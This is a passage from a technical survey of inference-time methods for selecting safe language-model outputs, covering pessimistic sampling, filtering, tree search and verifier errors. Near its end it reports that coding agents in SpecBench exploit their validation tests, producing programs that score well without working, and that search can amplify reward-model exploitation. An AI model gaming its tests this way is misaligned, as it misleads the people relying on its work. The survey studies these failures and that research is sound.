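| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, pessimism turned every loss into a gain, though the gains for the two Phi models were within the noise. With ArmoRM, it did slightly worse than best-of-N for three base policies and clearly worse for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues note that their rule can be too conservative when the reward model already underrates outputs. A small enough β would make the rule behave like best-of-N, so the loss with Mistral-7B presumably came from the values of β they tried.

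The comparison is biased towards pessimism because it tunes β but fixes N at 8,192. Best-of-N with a tuned N did about as well. Sriraman and Block, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, think the same results mostly favour tuned best-of-N, which was either more accurate or needed fewer samples. Pessimism was less affected by a poor setting. For Mistral-7B, its accuracy declined less than that of best-of-N over a range of β values, but avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning.

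These tests could not show the main advantage the theory predicts, because a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference with finer grading, such as marking each proof as well as its final answer. Their one test with graded quality, on 128 open-ended requests, was too noisy to separate the two methods. When outputs are simply safe or unsafe, pessimism therefore helps in practice mostly by protecting against choosing too large an N.

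### When good outputs are rare

To choose β or M well, a developer needs to know the coverage and the reward model's error, but can observe neither for a new prompt. Developers usually try several values on prompts with trusted labels. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) selects outputs with a model that compares them in pairs, and reports that win rates hardly depend on the regularisation setting, so this method may need less tuning.

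A value of β that works on ordinary prompts can fail badly on attacked ones. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β was about 0.003, so the rule can make an output at most 317 times as likely as it is under the base policy. If an attack leaves only one output in 1,000 safe, the rule returns a safe output at most 32% of the time, even with a perfect reward model and unlimited samples. Choosing at random from the top 1/316 of outputs has almost the same limit. With a perfect reward model, best-of-N with N = 4,600 would return a safe output 99% of the time.

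Staying close to the base policy is a safe default only when most of its outputs are acceptable. A smaller β would let the rule select rarer safe outputs, but it would also make errors in the scores more harmful.

### Caution after a safety filter

Wachi and colleagues adapted pessimism to outputs that have passed a safety filter. Their method, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, clips the reward scores to a fixed range of width R and calculates weights as in InferenceTimePessimism, but only among accepted outputs. It then samples one of these outputs with probability proportional to its weight. If the filter accepts nothing, the system can abstain.

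Let κ be the contamination, the unsafe share of accepted outputs. For every N, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most

κ + √( (R/β) × κ(1 − κ) ).

The weights keep the coverage coefficient, measured against the accepted outputs, at no more than 1 + R/β. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much the chance of returning an unsafe output can differ from κ.

Pessimistic sampling largely removes the worst case for filtering and ranking, in which a rare unsafe output won whenever the system drew it, even if it scored only 0.01 higher than the other outputs. With β = 1, that output gets a weight of at most 1.01, so its chance of being selected stays at about 0.0001 for any N.

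In the simulation where one accepted candidate in 40 was unsafe and plain ranking eventually failed almost every time, the formula gives a limit of 34% on the failure rate at β = 1, and the measured rate was only 1.5% to 2.4% at every N up to 8,192. Smaller values of β are less cautious, and at N = 8,192 the rate rose to 4.2% for β = 0.1 and 15.2% for β = 0.02. Average true reward was highest for β between about 0.5 and 1, so in this case caution did not reduce quality.

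The results with real language models depended on the reward model. With Beaver, which had made plain ranking less safe as N grew, pessimistic sampling kept the share of unsafe responses closer to the rate for random choice among accepted responses. With Skywork, plain ranking was safer, with 6.8% of returned responses unsafe against 8.7% for pessimistic sampling. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe responses, so limiting its influence lost most of the improvement. Wachi and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, and a smaller value would probably have brought the Skywork result closer to that of plain ranking.

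No setting of β can identify the unsafe outputs that the filter let through. If every accepted output has the same weight, the system returns an unsafe one with probability exactly κ. It can do better only if the reward model tends to score safe outputs higher. The rule treats a safe and an unsafe output identically when they have the same score.

The guarantee also prevents the unsafe rate from falling far below κ. On the attacked prompt where 32% of accepted outputs are unsafe, a very cautious rule would still return an unsafe output about a third of the time. At R/β = 4, the value used in the simulation, the upper limit for that prompt exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee. Lowering κ requires a filter that accepts fewer unsafe outputs relative to safe ones, or a base policy that produces fewer unsafe outputs.

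## How tree search works and what accurate partial scores save

Best-of-N and the more cautious rules derived from it score only finished outputs, while tree search also scores unfinished ones. When these partial scores are accurate, the computation needed to find a safe output can grow in proportion to the output's length instead of exponentially.

The possible outputs for a prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt, each branch adds one step, and each node is everything written so far. A path from the root to a leaf is a complete output. Best-of-N draws N such paths independently, even if many of them begin the same way.

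A step can be a token, a sentence or a longer block. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), smaller steps allow more flexible guidance and more precise feedback, but they make the tree larger, so the search requires more computation.

### An output of ten steps

Suppose an output has ten steps, each step is safe with probability 0.8 regardless of the earlier steps, and one unsafe step makes the whole output unsafe. A complete output is then safe with probability 0.8^10, or 0.107. Rejection sampling needs 1/0.107 = 9.3 complete outputs on average, or 93 steps.

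If the verifier detects an unsafe step immediately, the system can abandon the output there and start again. It then generates an average of 4.5 steps per output instead of 10, so the total falls to 42 steps. This saves more than half of the computation, although each new attempt still starts from the first step.

*Step-by-step rejection sampling* keeps the safe steps and redraws only the unsafe one. Each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 draws on average, so ten steps take 12.5. The gap widens quickly for longer outputs:

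| Steps in the output | Finish every output | Stop at the first unsafe step | Redraw only the unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93 | 42 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 1,735 | 429 | 25 |
| 50 | 3.5 million | 350,000 | 62.5 |

In the ten-step case, step-by-step checking takes more verifier calls than sampling whole outputs: 12.5, one per proposed step, against 9.3. But the calls cover less text. The verifier reads 69 steps in total if it rereads the output from the start each time, and only 12.5 if it stores its work on the earlier text, compared with 93 for whole outputs.

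If verifier calls take a lot of compute, the system can check less often. With checks only after steps five and ten, each block of five steps passes with probability 0.33, so it takes about three draws on average. The full output then takes an average of 30.5 step generations and 6.1 verifier calls, both fewer than with whole-output sampling. By contrast, checking a 400-token answer after every token takes at least 400 calls.

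The example assumes that an unsafe step can be recognised at once and that a safe beginning never makes later steps riskier. These assumptions do not always hold in real text, where "You will need a battery" could begin either the kit answer or the wiring plan.

### When the saving is exponential

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case where the saving is exponential. A model writes D tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros. A complete output is right with probability 2^(−D) and takes D calls to the model, so whole-output rejection takes D × 2^D calls on average. A perfect process verifier determines whether a partial output can still lead to an acceptable one. Checking each token with it takes two draws per token on average, or 2D calls to the model for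 the whole string. At D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

They also prove that some tasks are intractable for any algorithm without such a verifier. In their construction, an output is acceptable if it has an even number of ones. The model writes D − 1 random binary digits, then a last digit that makes the number of ones odd unless the first D − 1 digits match a secret string. An algorithm can find the secret string only by trying it, so it needs on the order of 2^(D−1) calls. A perfect process verifier would make the task easy, but building one would require knowing the secret string.

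Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, state the general rule. Let π* be the distribution the system should sample from, such as the base policy restricted to its safe outputs. The cost of whole-output rejection grows with

C_seq = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all complete outputs y.

With perfect partial scores, working step by step takes at most about C_act × H step generations, up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, and C_act is the largest value of the same ratio for any single step, given the steps before it. In the ten-step example, C_act is 1.25, which gives the 12.5 step generations, and C_seq is 9.3. The ratio for a complete output is the product of the ratios for its steps, so C_seq can reach 2^H when C_act is only 2.

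Tree search saves much less when a single step accounts for most of the difficulty. Suppose an attack leaves one output in 1,000 safe because the model nearly always agrees to help in its first sentence, and every output that begins with a refusal stays safe. C_act is then 1,000, the same as C_seq. Checking each step takes about 1,000 first sentences and nine more steps, or 1,009 step generations, compared with 10,000 for generating whole outputs. The saving is about tenfold, matching the number of steps in an output, and it doesn't grow as safe outputs become rarer. The rule gives only an upper limit here because it applies the worst ratio to every step. The image-and-text models described earlier, which seldom produced a safe next step until the experimenters inserted a safety-related token, may be an example of difficulty concentrated in one step.

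### What a partial score should estimate

Checking whether a beginning can still lead to an acceptable output is not a useful test for most text. Almost any opening can end safely if the model breaks off and apologises, so a verifier that used this test would accept nearly everything until very late in the output.

Even with a perfect verifier, this distorts how often the system returns each output. In another example from Botta and colleagues, an output is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. The verifier accepts every token before the last. If the first D − 1 tokens are all ones, it accepts only a zero as the last token, so that string appears twice as often as any other acceptable string.

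A better score is the expected true reward if the base policy finishes the output from here. Researchers call this the *value function*:

V*(y_1…y_h) = average of r*(y) over complete outputs y that the base policy writes after y_1…y_h.

When every output is either safe or unsafe, V* is the probability that the finished output will be safe. In the ten-step example, it is 0.11 at the start, 0.33 after five safe steps, 1 after ten, and 0 after any unsafe step. For the fireworks prompt, an opening that recommends a certified firing system might have a value of 0.95. An opening that lists safety warnings might have a value of only 0.6, because the disguised plan begins that way too.

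With exact values, the system can choose each next step with probability proportional to

π_ref(y_h | y_1…y_(h−1)) × V*(y_1…y_h).

The value of a node is the average value of its possible next steps, so this rule multiplies each step's ordinary probability by V*(y_1…y_h) / V*(y_1…y_(h−1)). Over a whole output, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

π_ref(y) × r*(y) / V*(start).

When every output is either safe or unsafe, this is exactly the base policy restricted to its safe outputs. The system needs to follow only one path, so it doesn't have to choose among candidates at the end. To sample from the rule, it can draw steps from the base policy until it accepts one, accepting each with probability V*(new) / (M × V*(old)), where M is at least as large as any ratio V*(new) / V*(old). This takes M draws per step on average. In the ten-step example, M is 1.25, so the system accepts every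 safe step and rejects every unsafe one.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) also proves that one guided path is enough when the scores are perfect. It shows that without reliable partial scores, any method that comes reasonably close to the target distribution can need a number of operations proportional to L^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps and L limits how much one step can change the score. With L = 2 and T = 30, L^(2T/3) is about a million. The results also cover imperfect scores, whose errors can build up over a long output.

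### Learning values from rollouts

Nobody can calculate V* exactly for a language model, because that would mean averaging over every possible continuation. Developers estimate it from *rollouts*, which are outputs that the base policy completes in the ordinary way. As Rohatgi and colleagues describe, a popular method gives each rollout a final score r, pairs every beginning of the rollout with that score, and trains a model V to minimise the average of

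(V(y_1…y_h) − r(y_1…y_H))².

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, V approaches V*.

Zhu and Lu list several alternatives. One is to train the model so that each node's value matches the average value of its next steps. Another is to train a classifier to tell beginnings drawn from the target distribution apart from ordinary ones, and to use the classifier's odds as the value.

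The computation this training requires can decide whether tree search is worthwhile. Rohatgi and colleagues warn that the benefits of such methods are far from apparent once it is included. For a rough estimate, suppose there are 10,000 training prompts and each output has ten steps. Eight complete rollouts per prompt take 800,000 step generations and 80,000 final verdicts, but most beginnings appear in only one rollout, so their label is a single "safe" or "unsafe". Generating one output per prompt and drawing eight continuations from each of its nine unfinished beginnings gives much less noisy labels, but the continuations take 3.6 million step generations and 720,000 verdicts.

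In the ten-step example, step-by-step checking saves about 80 step generations per request compared with finishing every output. These savings would offset the generation needed to build the first data set after about 10,000 requests and the second after about 45,000, which a busy service could reach quickly. This leaves out training the value model, running it on every request, and obtaining the verdicts, which could easily be the largest expense if people provide them.

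Value functions are harder to train when safe outputs are rare. If one output in 1,000 is safe on an attacked prompt, eight rollouts will all be unsafe 99% of the time, and their labels won't show which openings are better. A good value function could save the most on attacked prompts, so developers may need many more rollouts for them, or a way to make safe rollouts more common in the training data. The value function is also specific to one base policy. A newer model may finish the same opening differently, so a developer who upgrades the base policy has to check the value function again and perhaps retrain it.

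Some process reward models instead give each step its own score, and the search has to combine these into one number. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) describe three common choices: the last score, the lowest score and the product of all the scores. They also used the model to score the whole partial answer as one block, which worked surprisingly well.

### Five ways to search the tree

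The main algorithms differ in how many partial outputs they store and how far they let the scores decide what happens next.

| Algorithm | What it stores | When it calls the verifier | Where it spends next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step rejection sampling | One partial output | After each proposed step | On the same step until a proposal passes |
| Beam search | A fixed number of partial outputs | On every proposed extension | Equally on the highest-scoring partial outputs |
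| REBASE | All partial outputs at the current depth, and the remaining budget | On every partial output at that depth | More on those with higher scores |
| Monte Carlo tree search | The whole tree, with visit counts and average results | After each rollout, or on each new node | On branches with good results or few visits |
| Particle filtering | N partial outputs | N times per step | On random copies, with higher scores copied more often |

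**Beam search** is the simplest way to use several candidates. If it keeps three partial outputs and extends each in three ways, every step takes nine generations and nine verifier calls, after which it keeps the three highest-scoring candidates.

Beam search can fail even with exact values. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, outputs are strings of 20 random binary digits. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always has a reward of about 0.002. The average reward after a first digit of 0 is about 0.001, half as much as after a 1, so beam search discards every string that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 candidates, leaving a reward of about 0.002. Sampling in proportion to value starts with 0 a third of the time and then picks 0 for each of the last ten digits, so it gets an average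 reward of at least 1/3.

Beam search fails here because it always keeps the highest-scoring nodes, and each node's score is an average of the rewards from its rollouts. It would succeed if the score were the best reward reachable from the node, but developers can't estimate that by averaging rollouts.

**REBASE**, short for reward balanced search, varies how many extensions each partial output gets. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, give partial output j, with score R_j, this number of extensions:

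B × exp(R_j/T) / Σ_k exp(R_k/T), rounded to a whole number.

B is the remaining budget, which starts at the desired number of complete outputs and falls by one with each completed output. T controls how strongly the scores matter. With a budget of ten and three partial outputs scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, T = 0.3 gives them seven, two and one extensions, while T = 0.1 gives all ten to the first.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.8% accuracy with 32 REBASE solutions and 45.5% with 256 independent samples. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. REBASE used about a seventh of the FLOPs. REBASE's advantage came mainly from hard problems, and the two methods performed about equally on easy ones.

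Those FLOPs appear to leave out the reward model. The total for sampling matches what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to generate about 280 tokens per solution. The reward model had 34 billion parameters, so scoring a solution once would take several times as many operations as generating it. Sampling scores each solution once, while REBASE scores it after every step. If a solution has ten steps and the reward model rereads it from the start each time, scoring 32 REBASE solutions takes as much reading as scoring 176 finished ones, and REBASE saves only about a third of the scoring. Storing the reward model's computation for earlier steps would restore most of the advantage.

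**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) builds the tree over many rounds. In each round it does the following:

1. Starting at the root, choose a branch at each node until it reaches a node to extend.
2. Add a new step there.
3. Complete the output with a rollout and score it, or estimate the new node's value with a learned model.
4. Update the averages and visit counts of all nodes on the path.

A common rule for the first step picks the branch with the highest value of

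Q_j + c × √(ln n / n_j),

where Q_j is the branch's average result so far, n_j is how often the search has visited it, n is the number of visits to its parent and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c = 1, branch A has averaged 0.7 over eight visits and branch B has averaged 0.5 over two. A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.57, so the search tries B again despite its lower average.

Many of the rollouts only help to estimate values and never become candidate answers. Wu and colleagues note that MCTS often generates dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods. In their mathematics tests, it did worse than independent sampling at every budget. Safety seldom offers a reliable check on the final answer, and Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where one exists, as in mathematics and programming.

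**Particle filtering**, also called sequential Monte Carlo, extends N partial outputs by one step each, scores them, and draws N replacements at random, favoring higher scores. Better-scoring partial outputs are likely to appear several times, and poor ones tend to disappear. Puri and colleagues use the same exponential weights as REBASE with T = 1, but sample from them instead of rounding, so a promising partial output with a mistakenly low score sometimes survives. The method makes N verifier calls per step. If the system reuses its computation for shared beginnings, it generates about as much text as N complete outputs contain.

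In the ten-step example, suppose the weights are proportional to the exact values and N = 4. The particle filter fails only if all four extensions are unsafe at the same step, so it returns a safe output 98.4% of the time. It generates 40 steps in ten parallel rounds. To match that success rate, drawing complete outputs in parallel would take 37 outputs, or 370 steps. Particle filtering uses more computation than step-by-step rejection sampling, which averages 12.5 step generations, but its waiting time is fixed.

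*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling accurately from the target distribution can take on the order of √H particles even with perfect scores, while step-by-step rejection needs one. The particles interfere with one another because each one's survival depends on the others' scores. The paper's modified version accepts or rejects each new step on its own score, and works with a single particle when scores are perfect. Repeated copying can also leave a set of near-identical outputs, which *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tries to reduce.

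Golowich and colleagues ran particle filtering and best-of-N 100 times each on every one of 500 competition math problems, with N = 32. Particle filtering was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. The accuracy of its partial scores did not fully explain this. When the researchers sharpened or flattened the scores on ten of the problems, settings that left the scores further from the true values often produced more correct answers, perhaps because they removed wrong solutions more aggressively.

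### Starting afresh or extending a branch

A search is *adaptive* if earlier scores affect where it uses its next computation. Best-of-N draws the same number of outputs no matter how good the first few are. Beam search uses scores to choose which partial outputs to extend, but gives each chosen one the same number of extensions. REBASE varies that number, but it starts new outputs from the root only at the beginning, so it can't start more if those turn out badly.

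*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces adaptive-branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS), which makes this choice at every node. Its nodes are complete answers, so it needs no partial scores. A branch leads from an answer to a revised version of it. Each node also has an option called GEN, which generates a new answer at that point. At the root, GEN starts afresh from the prompt.

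The search chooses options by *Thompson sampling*. It keeps a probability distribution for the score each option would produce, draws one random value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest value. An option is likely to be chosen if its scores have been good, or if the search has tried it so rarely that its distribution is still wide.

Suppose three fresh programs passed 20%, 30% and 10% of their tests, and two revisions of the best one passed 60% and 80%. One variant of AB-MCTS starts each option with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, then adds each score to the first parameter and 1 minus the score to the second. Fresh programs end up with Beta(1.1, 2.9), which has a mean of 0.28, and revisions with Beta(1.9, 1.1), which has a mean of 0.63. The next call will usually go to a revision and occasionally to a fresh program. Another variant estimates a separate average for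 each answer together with its revisions. A fresh answer starts a new group with an unknown average, so its predicted score is more uncertain.

Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on competitive programming problems, using public tests to guide the search and hidden tests to judge the final program. With GPT-4o, all variants beat repeated sampling and standard MCTS at most budgets up to 128 model calls. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed similarly at small budgets, and AB-MCTS pulled ahead after about 64 calls. On three machine-learning tasks, it usually beat repeated sampling, although one variant ended slightly behind on one task. The same number of calls can take more computation when some of them request revisions, because those requests include earlier answers and feedback on them.

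Later versions also let the search choose between models. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* combined three 2025 models, which together did much better on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test than any of them did alone. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), a system for writing code, gives every node a separate GEN option for each model, so the search can learn which model is most useful at that point.

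*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tested Thompson sampling as a replacement for random choice between sibling branches in an agent that competes in machine-learning contests. With all other settings fixed, Thompson sampling beat random choice in five of nine contests and tied in a sixth. This is weak evidence of better results, because an equally good method would win at least five of the eight untied contests 36% of the time. The clearer benefit was stability, as the number of runs counted as null in the paper fell by more than half.

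Whether to go wider or deeper also depends on the model. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that revising answers works well for instruction-tuned models, even with light feedback. Models with more varied answers benefit from drawing many separate answers, and going deeper helps them only when they get strong feedback on each step.

Another approach saves computation when the candidates are nearly the same. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, found that most continuations from the same point in a grade-school mathematics solution were almost identical in meaning. Their method measures how similar the proposed next steps are. When they are very similar, it keeps only the few highest-scoring ones and generates fewer continuations from each.

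The savings depended heavily on how wasteful the original search was. For MCTS with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the method cut average tokens per problem from 134,000 to 14,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. But ordinary beam search with the same model and scoring method already reached 87% with 10,000 tokens. For beam search with a smaller model and a process reward model, the method saved only 10%, and accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.0%. These tests measured whether answers were correct. In a safety system, two openings that look almost identical could differ in the one detail that makes an answer dangerous.

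## Tree search when partial scores are wrong

Scoring an output at every step gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. Checking every step can still produce safer outputs than checking once at the end, depending on how often the verifier accepts unsafe steps and whether its errors are independent.

### Ten steps with an imperfect check

Take the earlier output of ten steps, where each step is safe with probability 0.8 and one unsafe step makes the whole output unsafe. Suppose the check accepts 95% of safe steps and 5% of unsafe ones, its errors are independent, and the system redraws each step until one passes. An accepted step is then safe with probability

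0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.987,

so all ten steps are safe with probability 0.987^10, or 88%. If the system instead draws complete outputs and checks each one once, with the same error rates, only 70% of accepted outputs are safe. Checking whole outputs also takes more computation, with 68 step generations on average against 13.

Step checks do better here because an unsafe output contains 2.2 unsafe steps on average, and each one has to pass the check separately. But a partial output gives a verifier less evidence than a finished one, so step checks will usually have higher error rates. The table keeps tau at 0.95 and varies the share of unsafe steps that the step check accepts.

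| Unsafe steps accepted (f) | Returned outputs that are fully safe | Step generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 13.1 |
| 5% | 88% | 13.0 |
| 14% | 70% | 12.7 |
| 30% | 47% | 12.2 |
| 50% | 29% | 11.6 |

When f for the step checks is above about 14%, they give less safe outputs than a single check at the end with f = 5%. A step check could plausibly have an f of 50% when the harm is not yet visible, as in the earlier sentence about needing a battery.

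A poor step check can still be useful before a good final check. If the step check accepts half of all unsafe steps, and a final check with f = 5% makes errors independently of it, 89% of returned outputs are safe and the search takes about 37 step generations. If both checks miss the same problems, the final check helps much less.

### When the errors are correlated

Suppose the verifier misses every unsafe step on 5% of prompts and none on the rest. Step checks and whole-output checks then both return a safe output about 95% of the time, and resampling doesn't help on the affected prompts. Step checks still take less computation, but they lose their safety advantage because the verifier is no more likely to catch an output with several unsafe steps than an output with one.

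Correlated false rejections can be worse. Suppose the check rejects every safe next step at 5% of the points in an output and accepts every safe step elsewhere. The average tau is still 0.95, and f is still 5%. At the bad points, only an unsafe step can pass, and the system keeps drawing until one does. The share of fully safe outputs falls from 88% to 53%. A limit on draws per step would prevent most of this damage, since the system needs about 100 draws at a bad point and 1.2 elsewhere. At the limit, the system could abstain or go back to an earlier step.

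### Small errors that grow and scores that arrive late

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that step-by-step sampling can fail even when every partial score is close to correct. In their first example, the base policy writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The approximate score is correct except for partial strings ending in *a*, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. Step-by-step sampling should choose *a* and *b* equally often, but it chooses *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

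For ε = 0.1, that is 52.4% instead of 50%, which hardly matters for one letter. Over H letters, the expected number of extra a's grows in proportion to εH, while the random variation in the number of a's grows only as √H. The *total variation distance* between the sampled distribution and the target (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event) therefore grows as ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. At ε = 0.1, it is about 0.37 for 400 letters and 0.98 for 10,000.

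Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the errors change only which acceptable strings appear. But a string of 50 a's is 117 times as likely as a string of 50 b's, although they should be equally likely. If a safety score overrated the typical steps of a disguised plan by the same 10%, the sampler could be just as biased towards that plan.

The errors grow because the score of a partial output differs from the average score of its possible next steps. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the errors do not grow if the approximate scores are the exact values for some other reward. There is no particular reason to expect a separately trained value model to meet that condition.

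In the second example, the scores arrive one step late. Outputs are strings of random binary digits, and the target distribution favours ones, so each digit should be 1 with probability 0.73. The score of each partial string is the true value of that string without its last digit. A partial string therefore gets the same score whether its last digit is 0 or 1, and step-by-step sampling chooses between them at random. The score reflects a digit only after the next one is added, when the sampler can no longer change the earlier digit.

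A safety check could have the same problem. "Connect the two wires" might look harmless until the next step shows what they are attached to. If the check then rejects every continuation, a system that can redraw only the latest step cannot go back and replace the earlier one.

### How beam search loses good branches

Another weakness of beam search is that it permanently discards partial outputs with low scores. If each step has a 97% chance of keeping at least one good branch, the chance that one remains is 74% after 10 steps and only 40% after 30.

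In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to generate solutions. One kind of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution, and another predicted whether each step was correct. For the main comparison, they had both methods produce the same number of complete solutions, from 1 to 32, and measured how often at least one was right.

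On GSM8K, beam search guided by the step-correctness verifier was over 20 percentage points ahead of independent sampling with a single solution, but it was behind at 16. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided by the other verifier at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows beam search's lead over independent sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

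| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Chance of success, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step correctness, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Step correctness, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

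The losses were larger still when the verifier's training data excluded the difficulty level being tested. With the verifier that estimated the chance of success, the deficit on level 5 problems at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of failed searches produced a valid partial solution at some step and then discarded every valid one. These failures were most common when few candidates were valid, which is also when a good search could save the most computation.

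The comparison favours search because beam search drew eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, and so generated far more text than independent sampling for the same number of finished solutions. Some of its early lead may come from this extra text. But the measure of success favours independent sampling, because finding at least one right answer among 32 rewards variety, while a deployed system has to return a single answer.

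*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of returned answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Best-of-eight, using the score at the end of each solution, averaged 72.7%. The most accurate tree search, a form of beam search, averaged 71.9% and generated considerably more tokens. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so tree search's extra computation did not measurably improve accuracy.

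The partial scores were less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the tree searches. The version tested used scores only from finished solutions. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, averaged only 46%.

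Less strict selection can keep more good branches. Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed rule of keeping the highest-scoring candidates with random selection weighted by score. In tests, this raised the share of individual selection steps that kept a valid partial solution by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. They did not measure how much it improved complete searches.

### Reward hacking inside the search

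Each selection step in a beam search is a small best-of-N, so it can select a badly overrated partial output for the same reason that best-of-N can select an overrated finished one. The search then generates its next candidates from that partial output.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a search that keeps one partial solution at each step. Suppose n_g candidates can still lead to a right answer and n_b cannot. Their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, and apart from those errors, no good candidate leads a bad one by more than Γ. For any number a, the probability of keeping a bad candidate is at least

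Φ(a)^(n_g) × (1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^(n_b)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The first factor is the chance that every good candidate's error stays below aσ. The second is the chance that at least one bad candidate's error is large enough to overcome both aσ and the lead Γ.

With one good candidate among 16 and Γ = 2σ, the best choice of *a* gives a failure probability of at least 20%. If the search faces the same odds at each of ten steps, it has at most an 11% chance of staying on a good path. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also adds bad ones that might score extremely high. A beam that keeps *w* partial solutions is safer, because it fails only if at least *w* bad candidates outscore every good one.

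A wide beam helps less if its members are nearly identical, since the verifier probably misjudges them all in the same way. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the m partial solutions with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of all pairwise similarities),

where the sum includes each solution's similarity to itself and B reflects how wrong the scores might be. For four identical solutions, the sum is 16 and the penalty is 4B. For four unrelated ones, it is 4 and the penalty is 2B.

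They tested this with two small models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the new method was 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary beam search. In a test on 100 problems, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. Ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and the new method lost 1.4%. The penalty protects against overrating a cluster of similar solutions, but it cannot identify which cluster is overrated. In a safety system, choosing varied partial outputs could also keep an unsafe branch that a stricter search would have dropped.

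Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a selection step can usefully compare. They assume that exactly one candidate is right, that its true quality is Δ higher than that of the others, and that all scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ. The limit is then

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

This gives about 3 candidates when Δ = σ, 16 when Δ = 2.33σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ. A modest improvement in the verifier can therefore allow a much wider search.

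The formula is too pessimistic as a stopping rule. With 16 candidates and Δ = 2.33σ, the right candidate still wins about 70% of the time, while a random pick is right only 6% of the time. The formula also treats every additional candidate as wrong, although more sampling would normally produce more right ones.

Experiments by Dalal and colleagues support the point that the scorer matters more than the width of the beam. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With a process reward model, keeping four partial solutions instead of generating one raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When they instead scored steps by the probability the generating model assigned to the text, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. They compared search only with a single sample, so the gains are compatible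 with the finding that best-of-N does as well. They also tested no beam wider than four, so the results don't show whether accuracy with the process reward model would eventually fall as the beam widened.

Coding agents show a similar problem in a more realistic setting. *SpecBench* (2026) tracks how much agents exploit their validation tests as a search proceeds. More search did not reliably remove this reward hacking, and the most severe cases often became worse. Longer searches gave agents more chances to improve genuine programs, but also to find programs that scored well without working properly.

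Reward model errors can spread further when a search reuses earlier outputs as examples. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) studies a method that keeps high-scoring answers in the prompt while the model writes new ones. It warns that if the reward model is wrong, answers that exploit it are more likely to stay in the prompt and lead the model to write similar ones. Independent sampling avoids this because an overrated output has no effect on what the model generates next.

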